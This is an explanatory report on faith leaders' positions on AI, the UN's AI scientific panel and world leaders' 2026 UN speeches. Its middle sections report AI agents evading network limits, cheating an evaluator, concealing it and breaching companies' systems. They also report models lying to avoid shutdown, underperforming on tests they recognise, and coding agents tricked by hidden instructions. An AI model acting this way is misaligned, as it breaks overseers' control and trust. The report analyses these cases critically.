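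The Archbishop of Canterbury called AI a "remarkable product of human creativity", as Anglican Communion News Service's *Archbishop of Canterbury leads House of Lords debate on the human impact* (2026) reports, and said it was already making childbirth safer. She worried mainly about relationships and abuse. Christian Today's *Archbishop of Canterbury highlights benefits and risks of AI* describes her concern for lonely people who turn to chatbots, and her warning that some users role-play child sexual abuse and rape with them, which could make such abuse seem normal. She also feared a "fundamental breakdown in trust across society", according to Church Times' *Potentially harmful AI risks ‘fundamental breakdown in trust across society’* (2026).

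Mullally asked for regulation. Lewis reports in *Archbishop says AI should 'serve not diminish humanity'* that she called the existing rules "wholly inadequate" and wanted a "pro-human framework". The harms she described are already happening, so Parliament could act on them without settling any argument about superintelligence. Anglican Ink's *Mullally to the Lords on AI* (2026) points out that she did not discuss war, where the pope has made some of his most specific demands.

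The Church of England had earlier focused on jobs. In February 2024 its General Synod, the church's elected assembly, overwhelmingly approved a motion affirming the "dignity and value of purposeful work – whether paid or unpaid", according to the Church of England's *Synod affirms work key human dignity and purpose face AI revolution* (2024).

The World Council of Churches, whose members are mainly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox, has the position closest to the Vatican's request for international rules. Richardson reports that in June 2023 the council urged governments to work towards a shared international standard for regulating AI. A council meeting in August 2025 was about global inequality, a concern it shares with Leo and with many governments in Africa and Asia.

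### Appeals to the companies

Some religious leaders would rather influence developers directly. Gerrit Gong, one of the twelve apostles of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, called for a "Faith and Ethics AI Evaluation" in Rome in October 2025, according to the church's *Elder Gong Invites Faith and Ethics Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). It would check, among other things, whether AI models portray religions accurately and respectfully. His church approves of AI for learning and teaching, but its handbook says AI cannot replace divine inspiration. A company could adopt such an evaluation fairly easily, but it would do little about the dangers that worry the signatories of the superintelligence statement, since a model can portray religions accurately and still be unsafe.

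The Faith-AI Covenant, a project involving several religions, held its first meeting in New York in spring 2026. Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met Hindu, Sikh, Bahá'í, Greek Orthodox, Jewish and other participants, according to AP's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). Joanna Shields, a former technology executive who is a partner in the project, said that regulation "can't keep up" and hoped for principles that companies would follow. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis pointed out a difficulty, saying that "religious communities see priorities differently." IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* reports that the organisers planned further meetings in six cities, including Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

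### Where the evidence is thin

Much less is on record from leaders of other traditions. Richardson surveys many of these traditions but acknowledges that some have made no formal statement and that individual members speak instead. The table shows whose views the survey relies on.

| Tradition | Who speaks | Main worries | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge; Mayssoun Olabi, a journalist | AI as an instrument of power or an object of near-worship; unreliable religious rulings | A right to refuse AI; appropriate use |
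| Jewish | David Zvi Kalman, a fellow at Harvard | Loss of human agency; harm to children; AI in war | Community norms, such as Sabbath limits on technology |
| Eastern Orthodox | Elizabeta Kitanovich, a professor in Brussels | Idolatry; machines that take over moral decisions | AI that assists human judgement and never replaces it |
| Buddhist | Scholars; the Dalai Lama as host of a conference | Loss of free attention, especially among children | Policies that protect attention; technology guided by compassion |
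| Sikh | Jasjit Singh, a scholar | Surveillance, discrimination, economic exclusion | Use of AI for selfless service; accountability |
| Shinto | Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister | Machines with near-sacred status; centralised AI | Local, accountable systems |

Only the Dalai Lama leads a religious community. He brought together more than 120 academics, scientists and policymakers in October 2025 but, by Richardson's account, made no demands of governments. Tang is a politician from a country where Shinto has few followers. According to the survey, Buddhists with Western influences tend to stress climate and existential risks, while some Buddhists in Asia welcome robot monks.

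Richardson's Hindu entry is the weakest because it uses the New Delhi summit declaration, which governments negotiated. A September 2025 meeting in Haridwar is slightly better evidence, because a Hindu movement, the All World Gayatri Pariwar, hosted it with the Future of Life Institute. Its subject was how to integrate AI with spirituality, so the hosts apparently saw AI as something to adopt with care.

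It is also hard to know how well any of these statements represent believers. After the signing in Hiroshima, the Vatican said the Rome Call was "representative of most people on the planet", because 85% of people identify with a religion and leaders of all the major ones had signed. That doesn't follow, since most believers have never heard of the document and many belong to traditions in which no leader can sign for them.

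Votes are better evidence of a denomination's views. Richard Land, who led the Southern Baptists' ethics commission until 2013, wrote in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that resolutions bind no Baptist but are a serious sign of the denomination's consensus. Delegates overwhelmingly approved the AI resolution, but it called for careful development and human dignity, which almost nobody opposes, and the vote did not cover a prohibition on superintelligence. Lifeway cites a survey in which 61% of American Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, but people can worry about computer-written sermons without having any view on extinction.

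## What has the United Nations built to deal with AI risk?

Pope Leo and the World Council of Churches both want international rules for AI, and the UN is the obvious place to negotiate them. So far its members have set up two bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting on AI governance called the Global Dialogue. The experts assess the evidence, and governments and others then discuss it. Neither body can make rules, inspect companies or stop projects. But the panel has worked much faster than UN bodies usually do. By September 2026 it had described the danger of losing control of AI in far more detail than any summit declaration had.

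### From an ethics text to a vote

UNESCO acted first, in November 2021, when its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The recommendation is voluntary and asks governments to protect human rights, keep people responsible for decisions, and avoid using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It came out a year before ChatGPT, so its drafters could not have had today's general-purpose models in mind.

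In October 2023 Guterres appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. While it was working, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote. The United States proposed the first, in March 2024, on safe and trustworthy AI. China proposed the second, in July, on helping developing countries build their skills and infrastructure. Each country co-sponsored the other's text.

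The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. According to SpaceDaily, its members wrote that AI could not be left "to the whims of markets alone" and asked first for a scientific panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. They also proposed a regular policy dialogue and a global fund. They considered but did not recommend an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, which they thought might become necessary if the risks grew.

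Within days, governments included both the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the Assembly adopted at its Summit of the Future that month, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

Governments took another eleven months to agree on the design of the two bodies. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, with some say over its administration and more over its membership. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution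 79/325, which created both bodies and kept them out of military matters. Oweke calls the resolution vague and says governments settled for it because they could not agree on anything fuller.

Guterres then recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations. The other 72 member states did not vote, so about three-fifths of the membership voted in favor. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States had asked for a recorded vote because it objected to the panel's creation. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had to be a vote.

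### The forty members

Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. Its members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. The United States voted against the panel but has two members on it, as do China and Germany. Most members are computer scientists, but the panel also includes Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. All members serve until February 2029 in a personal capacity and do not speak for a government or an employer.

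Independence from employers may be harder to achieve. Oweke points out that four of the forty members have their main job at a big American technology company, and he doubts that the panel can shield its experts from industry. Those four are too few to outvote the rest, and without anyone from industry the panel would know less about how companies build frontier models. But companies also pay for much of the research that the other members have to assess, and choosing different members would not change that.

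According to Oweke, governments wanted to draw the panel's secretariat from several UN agencies rather than give it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete with one another for money and responsibilities. The secretariat includes people from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, but that office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate it. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

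### What the preliminary report found

The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven domains and deals with much more than catastrophe. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published the report on 1 July.

| Domain | Main finding | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Science and trajectories | Progress has not slowed and may be speeding up | The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can do doubles every four to seven months |
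| Science, health, education and agriculture | Purpose-built tools bring real gains where people and infrastructure are ready | In a Turkish trial, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but worse in a later test |
| The economy | Gains are not automatic, and nobody knows who will get them | Employment of young Americans in exposed jobs fell by roughly 15% in relative terms; Danish data show almost no effect |
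| Security, systems and environment | AI agents give attackers many more targets | Hidden instructions tricked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | AI can persuade people on a large scale, whether or not its claims are true | Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Most languages are badly served, and children face greater risks | Software translating Tigrinya, an East African language, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" |
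| Governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, and few measure their own effect | Human oversight is not yet something that anyone can measure |

The panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. It is more worried that models may have memorised the answers to such tests, and that a test is no use for comparing models once they all score almost full marks. AI developers also design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel writes that without the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft get, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

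The panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other systems about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. It reports that deception is increasingly common in practice and that models may recognise when someone is testing them. Together, these problems are worse than either alone, because a model that recognises a test for dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on it. The company would then release the model with a good but unreliable safety result.

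The support for this part of the report is uneven. The panel states that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down, citing a survey of examples from 2024, which is old for a claim about current systems. It says elsewhere that the disobedience it describes took place in laboratories. Laboratory results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

The AI panel does not grade its confidence in its findings, unlike the UN's climate panel, which uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. The AI panel offers a "broad consensus" of its members, none of whom has to endorse every point. A reader cannot tell whether the members are as sure about deceptive models as they are about translation errors. The panel lists areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects on jobs and economic growth, and how far AI helps people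 outside government to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, though the panel offers the list only as examples.

According to the UN panel's preliminary report, reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist yet. At the launch, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. The report's claim is stronger than his, because scientists can guarantee very little about any powerful technology.

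The panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need good evidence before they make costly decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. For example, economists could only measure the effect on young workers' employment after companies had adopted the technology, and studies from two countries still disagree. A government may reasonably wait another two years for better data on unemployment, because it can correct a mistake later. But with an uncontrolled AI system or an engineered pandemic, it might not have clear evidence of the danger until the disaster is already happening.

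The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests testing models in more realistic environments, developing tools that show what is happening inside them, and monitoring them after release, partly through databases of incidents. These would all produce evidence sooner, but I don't think they remove the dilemma for the worst cases, where governments would still have to decide based on near misses and theory.

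### The brief on losing control

On 21 September 2026, just before world leaders spoke at the General Assembly, the panel published its first thematic brief. It covered the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating, which was in some ways a near miss.

According to the summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access between May and July and communicated between test runs meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of two companies' systems. Nobody directed the individual steps. The Arabic-language news site El Balad reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the panel examined.

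The panel uses the case to distinguish two kinds of failure. An ordinary AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the question, and making it more competent usually helps. A misaligned system consistently works towards something its user does not want, and greater competence can make this worse because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel puts the incident in the second group. OpenAI had not told the agents to cheat, but they adopted that goal, which gave them a reason to reach the internet, where they came into contact with real systems.

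The panel's immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. Network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and the response all failed at once. Its more serious lesson is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

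The incident is good evidence for the first lesson and for part of the second. It shows that agents can pursue a goal nobody gave them, and hide it, outside a laboratory experiment on misbehaviour. But the safeguards were poor, so the break-out is weak evidence of how well strong ones would hold. The panel's case for worrying that stronger safeguards could also fail depends on its wider reading of the research and on the trend in capabilities.

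The panel does not estimate the likelihood of catastrophe because, it says, no reliable estimate exists. Some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, according to the panel, while others dismiss both as highly unlikely. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a reason to expect that people will stay in charge. It says only that stopping this incident is no assurance about the next one. It defines loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does, covering any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Even so, it describes the incident as one in which the risk factors came together, not as a loss of control in itself.

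The panel's brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger through incident reporting, outside scrutiny and several layers of protection. It makes no recommendations and leaves governments to choose. But it also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", because a failure in one company can spread across borders. The UN Charter makes collective security the Security Council's responsibility, so this is a fairly pointed remark from a body that is not supposed to prescribe policy.

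Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the panel's account in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that harmful shortcuts became the logical route because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits. They want governments to hold the company liable, and they think talk of loss of control shifts the blame from the company to the model. Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel.

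They also dislike the panel's language. The panel warns that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and imply no humanlike mind, but then writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their own reward for the good of the group. This is a fair criticism of the writing, but it weakens the argument less, because an agent that conceals a break-in is just as hard to supervise whether or not it has humanlike intentions.

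The two accounts differ less on blame than they appear to, since both say that the way OpenAI set up and trained its agents produced the behaviour. A company can be liable for a misaligned agent, as it can for a faulty brake. They disagree about whether liability is enough. Tucker and colleagues say it is already sufficient grounds for action and avoids a contested story about catastrophe. The panel calls it an established tool, but notes that causation and reasonable care are hard to prove for advanced AI, and that some losses would be too large for any one firm to cover. Liability looks adequate for the Hugging Face break-in, but if a disaster caused losses greater than the responsible company could cover, a court could only divide up the company's remaining assets.

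### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the preliminary report came out, which left ministers very little time to read it. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, which drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Attendance was itself an achievement because, by one UN estimate in the preliminary report, 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the other main discussions of AI governance.

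The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups, which included companies, researchers and campaigners, ranked safety first.

The consultation form, as the OECD (2026) received it, asked respondents to choose up to four themes as priorities for urgent action. If the ranking comes from that question, as seems likely, a government could pick both capacity-building and safety, and a low rank for safety need not mean indifference. The form also listed "transparency, accountability, and human oversight" as a separate theme, which some people worried about loss of control may have chosen. Still, the difference fits the move from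 safety to access at the AI summits. A minister whose country has few AI engineers may also reasonably doubt that it could do much about how agents in California behave.

The two days had four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, the AI divide (the gap between countries with the computing power, skills and data for AI and those without), safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Guterres raised the issue of controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. He also proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and a rule that all AI data centres must run on renewable energy by 2030.

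None of these proposals became an agreement. Instead, the two chairs issued a non-binding summary that governments had not negotiated. According to CADE, its recurring themes were the AI divide, infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The chairs also stressed that developing countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI, not only access to it. The panel had made the same point in July, warning that countries that rely on foreign models may gain access but lose practical control over standards and safeguards.

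In 2027, the panel is due to publish its first comprehensive report, and the second Dialogue will meet in New York. The Dialogue's chairs are then supposed to consult governments and look for "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. This will be the first time governments have to negotiate anything under this system, and the result will only be a statement of priorities.

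### Independent of governments, but accepted by them?

Oweke thinks the panel's success depends on balancing two risks: governments will ignore its scientists if they seem uninterested in governments' concerns, but nobody will trust the scientists if governments can edit their work.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up with the World Meteorological Organization in 1988, deals with this by giving governments a formal role. They help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Governments find it hard to disown the summary because every government present has agreed to its wording. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped lead to the climate convention two years later.

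The IPCC process is also slow. A cycle takes six or seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. A six-year assessment of AI that began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, would be coming out about now.

Governments set up the AI panel to report every year without needing their approval. They also gave it no plenary, the assembly of all member states that sets the IPCC's rules on matters like conflicts of interest. The panel can therefore publish unwelcome findings within weeks. However, no government has endorsed the findings, and any government can dismiss them as the work of forty individuals.

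The experience of the climate panel, the IPCC, suggests that government approval would not have made the United States more willing to accept the AI panel. American officials spent decades approving IPCC summaries, yet President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC in January 2026. An approval procedure can reassure a government that has doubts about the details, but it does little for one that objects to the whole exercise, as the United States does with the AI panel.

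Developing countries are a better test, because they voted for the panel after losing the argument about having a link to it. They are likely to judge it partly by its subjects, which the members have a lot of discretion to choose. The preliminary report gave plenty of space to neglected languages, weak infrastructure and unequal computing power, but the first brief was about an American company's agents. Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel started with that case. The case's timing and seriousness justify one brief, but a series on loss of control would probably lose the interest of many governments in Africa and Asia. The panel's planned subjects include child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work.

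The panel also has to stay "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and it has not always managed this. It writes in its preliminary report that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also describes a UN platform as a promising place for talks between developers, governments and scientists. That may be true, but it is effectively a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which created the panel.

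I think the panel can be independent and still be accepted by most governments if it keeps covering what they care about. But it also matters which governments accept it, because two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters.

### Speed, overlap and power

The panel now mostly works quickly, despite the common complaint that the UN is slow. Its members took four months to produce a report, and their brief appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. If anything, they risk being hasty. Oweke points out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". Governments move more slowly. Two years passed between the Advisory Body's proposal and the first brief, and the Dialogue meets for a couple of days a year.

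The complaint about duplication is stronger. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. According to Bengio and colleagues, over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers. The panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. In a consultation paper on the site of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, contributors asked the Dialogue not to create "parallel structures" but to connect existing efforts, including the AI summits, the OECD and several UN processes.

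Defenders of the panel usually reply that those venues are limited. The Safety Report, a product of the Bletchley summit, deals with general-purpose AI, while the panel also covers farming, schools and translation, and has a mandate from the whole General Assembly. This is a good defence of the panel's broader work, but on frontier AI the two overlap, and the panel mainly adds standing. A government that distrusts a project begun in Britain may listen to the same findings from a body with members from Senegal, Brazil, Russia and China.

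The lack of power is the most serious problem, though some of it is deliberate and defensible. Governments would never have let forty scientists write rules, and a panel that gave orders would soon lose its reputation for neutrality. The climate panel has no power over emissions either, but its findings still shaped a treaty.

Unlike climate scientists, who can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, the AI panel depends on developers for much of what it needs to know. For the September brief, it used what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose, along with an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The panel has no right to demand logs, question staff or test unreleased systems. It also cannot look at military AI, where governments keep the most secrets. The panel says that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging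 pattern, but developers do not have to report incidents to the UN.

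## What did world leaders say about AI danger at the UN in September 2026?

The UN panel left governments to decide how to respond to its findings on loss of control, and many stated their positions over the next two days. On 22 September 2026, Secretary-General Guterres asked the General Assembly for international oversight of AI. President Trump rejected the idea less than an hour later. The leaders of France, Brazil, Finland and Britain wanted stronger safeguards, though their concerns differed. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common safety standards, but the Council adopted nothing.

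### Guterres on power and accountability

This was Guterres's last speech to the Assembly as Secretary-General, because his second term ends in December. Último Segundo's *Secretário-geral da ONU alerta para avanço de guerras e IA* (2026) reports that he built it around four tests of power: war, inequality, climate change and AI. Six days earlier he had told reporters that runaway AI was one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and inequality, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

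His argument about AI was mainly about who holds power. According to ITWeb, he said that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly decide the balance between states, as territory, industry and finance used to. Mint quotes him on an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a handful of companies and individuals. He also described a transfer of power from people to machines, with AI agents "going rogue" and autonomous weapons entering real wars. In his view the danger is "technology without accountability", by which he meant capability that nobody oversees and decisions that nobody outside can examine.

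Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He compared the task with managing nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when rivals set up ways to reduce misunderstandings and control escalation. The best-known example is the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which they agreed on in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison has limits because private companies build frontier AI, but reducing misunderstandings in this way requires only that hostile governments keep talking.

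His two newer proposals were vaguer. He wanted governments to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", according to Boston 25 News. This is a weaker request than a pause, and he did not say who would judge what pace was responsible. He also called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework backed by independent oversight. The name resembles that of a voluntary guide that NIST, the American standards agency, published in 2023 to help organisations find and reduce the risks of their own AI systems. The big change would be independent oversight, which means someone other than the developer would check the work.

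Guterres thought governments should already agree that companies should not use children as test subjects for unregulated systems and that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he said. Pope Francis had asked the G7 for much the same thing two years earlier.

### Trump's reply

Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Guterres had not proposed a world regulator, but independent international oversight would take some decisions away from national governments, so Trump's objection had at least some basis.

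He also said the American government would now call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, in all its documents, arguing that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. In this field, "artificial" has always meant made by people, as in an artificial heart. Boston 25 News reports that the leaders who spoke after him continued to say "artificial intelligence".

The new name is confusing because researchers already reserve "superintelligence" for the vastly superhuman AI that Moore, Kim and hundreds of others want to prohibit until it is safe. If the word covers all AI, their proposal sounds like a ban on even ordinary tools such as translation software. The next day, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States was "the leader in frontier superintelligence". He presumably meant frontier AI, but anyone who knew only the older definition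 would have thought he was saying that American companies already had machines far beyond human ability.

Trump then said that the people who warn about AI are the same people who said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. He added that they had changed the name to climate change because the planet was cooling. Almost all of this is wrong. Boston 25 News traces the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report on when the world might pass 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming. The report said that extreme weather would become more dangerous and that cutting pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over the following 82 years, not that everyone would die. The planet has warmed by about 0.45 degrees in the past 12 years, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The UN's climate panel has had "climate change" in its name since 1988, so the term is not a recent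 replacement.

Trump's claim that "the same people" warn about climate change and AI is also mostly wrong. Guterres, who was in the room, does warn about both. But the best-known warnings about AI come from computer scientists and from the heads of American AI companies, two of whom were about to address the Security Council. Even if climate scientists had been badly mistaken, that would be little evidence about whether OpenAI can control its agents. The comparison may be more effective as politics than as an argument, because Americans already divide by party over climate change.

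Trump said that every major technology brings challenges, and that his government would watch this one "through the Department of Justice", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Prosecutors can deter a criminal who uses AI to steal, but they act after a crime and need someone to charge, so they are a poor defence against an AI agent that breaks into a company without anyone telling it to. Trump stressed the danger of losing to China. He said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

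Guterres made no comparable factual mistakes, but some of his language was imprecise. He said that AI's own creators admit they are becoming blind to it. Developers can measure much of what a model does, but they struggle to explain why it does it or predict what it will do next. Boston 25 News was wrong to write that the UN's new science report warned of a "slight but real" potential for catastrophe, because the panel had declined to estimate the likelihood.

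Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told the same outlet that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction movie and Trump had made it a nonissue. He wanted a debate about which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control. His criticism is fair about the killer robots but a little harsh on Guterres overall. Guterres did name some mechanisms, though he didn't explain how they would work.

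### Macron, Lula, Lee, Stubb and Burnham

Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron of France called for every region to have its own computing power and language models, and for the capacity to audit models without depending on "a handful of private actors". He also asked for more cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity, and for immediate action to protect children. A country with its own engineers can examine foreign models properly, which improves safety. But if every region builds frontier models, oversight becomes harder because more companies need auditing and more governments have to agree before anyone slows down.

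Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused a few AI companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, and said that failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, who had chaired the Security Council's debate on AI a year earlier, spoke mostly about who would benefit from AI. He said it would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it, and promised a global AI hub in South Korea where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would apply AI to climate, health and food.

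Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called AI the most consequential technology in human history and said that people should stay "in the driver's seat". He saw three choices (compete, cooperate or slow down) and preferred cooperation. The last two are harder to separate than he suggested, because a deliberate slowdown would itself take a lot of cooperation. A government that slows its own companies while others carry on mostly falls behind.

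Andy Burnham, Britain's new prime minister, said that people should heed the warnings about AI and that elected governments should make the important decisions, according to Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (2026). He wants a single set of global principles, with rules on transparency and access to AI models. Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* notes that he will have to persuade technology companies as well as governments. In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) also spoke at length about Russian disinformation, saying that the Kremlin spends about £1.3 billion a year on it and that AI would multiply the threat. Global principles would do little to prevent this kind of misuse by a hostile state if Russia ignored them.

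### What the Security Council heard from the experts

France held the Security Council presidency in September and called the meeting for the following afternoon. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. Four people briefed the members before the governments spoke: Yoshua Bengio for the scientific panel, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had reported that Bengio would go first.

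Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". He said the companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, and he asked for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before going ahead, much as a drug company does before selling a medicine. This was the most demanding of the four proposals, and it went well beyond the panel's brief, which had made no recommendations.

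Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI systems, or that a person, company or country could use the strongest models to impose its view of the world on everyone else, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. He asked for standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, and said that "labs in San Francisco" should not make the most important decisions alone. The second danger is close to Pope Leo's objection to a few people choosing the morality of AI, and Altman's company, OpenAI, is one of the few it could apply to.

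Amodei, speaking by video, said that four years ago AI could barely write a line of code, and that it now writes most of the code at Anthropic and solves famous, previously unsolved mathematical problems. He expected what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within a year or two, possibly sooner. He worried that terrorists could use models to make biological weapons and that people could lose control of the models. Hürriyet Daily News lists the agreements he asked for: a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

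The ban would be the easiest of these proposals to sign, but it would probably add the least. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 requires every state to keep them from terrorists. The convention has no inspectors, however, so common tests and a way to verify them would add something new, though they would also require governments to give something up.

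Altman and Amodei both said their companies would slow down for safety. Altman revealed that OpenAI had already done so on its own, and Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow as much as necessary. But a company can end a voluntary slowdown at any time, and Amodei acknowledged that the risks were too big for any one firm to manage. Large companies can also benefit from strict rules because they can afford compliance more easily than small competitors, so the details of the executives' proposals deserve close scrutiny. Bengio asked for stricter rules than they did, and that advantage doesn't explain his position because he sells no frontier models.

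Delangue saw the danger differently, although his company, Hugging Face, was the victim of the summer's most famous incident. He said the company had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and had chosen a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A safeguard that makes a model refuse to help with hacking can also stop a defender who needs to study an attack. Delangue concluded that the greatest danger was unequal access to AI, between attackers and defenders and between powerful countries and the rest. This view suits Hugging Face's business, which distributes freely downloadable models, but his example does support it.

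He also complained that describing AI in human terms and illustrating it with science fiction frightens the public needlessly. Barrot then compared AI with the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### What the five permanent members said

**France.** Barrot also compared the present to the start of the atomic age. He said the international community had to regulate AI now, as it had regulated the atom, to get the most from it and avoid the worst. He called for an international framework.

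British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband agreed with the executives that the world could not leave safety to them. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he set out three priorities: rigorous testing of frontier models, government visibility into what the companies are doing, and stronger national defences for when AI causes harm anyway. The third is a useful admission that tests will miss some problems. He said the leading companies had already committed to giving governments this visibility and should follow through.

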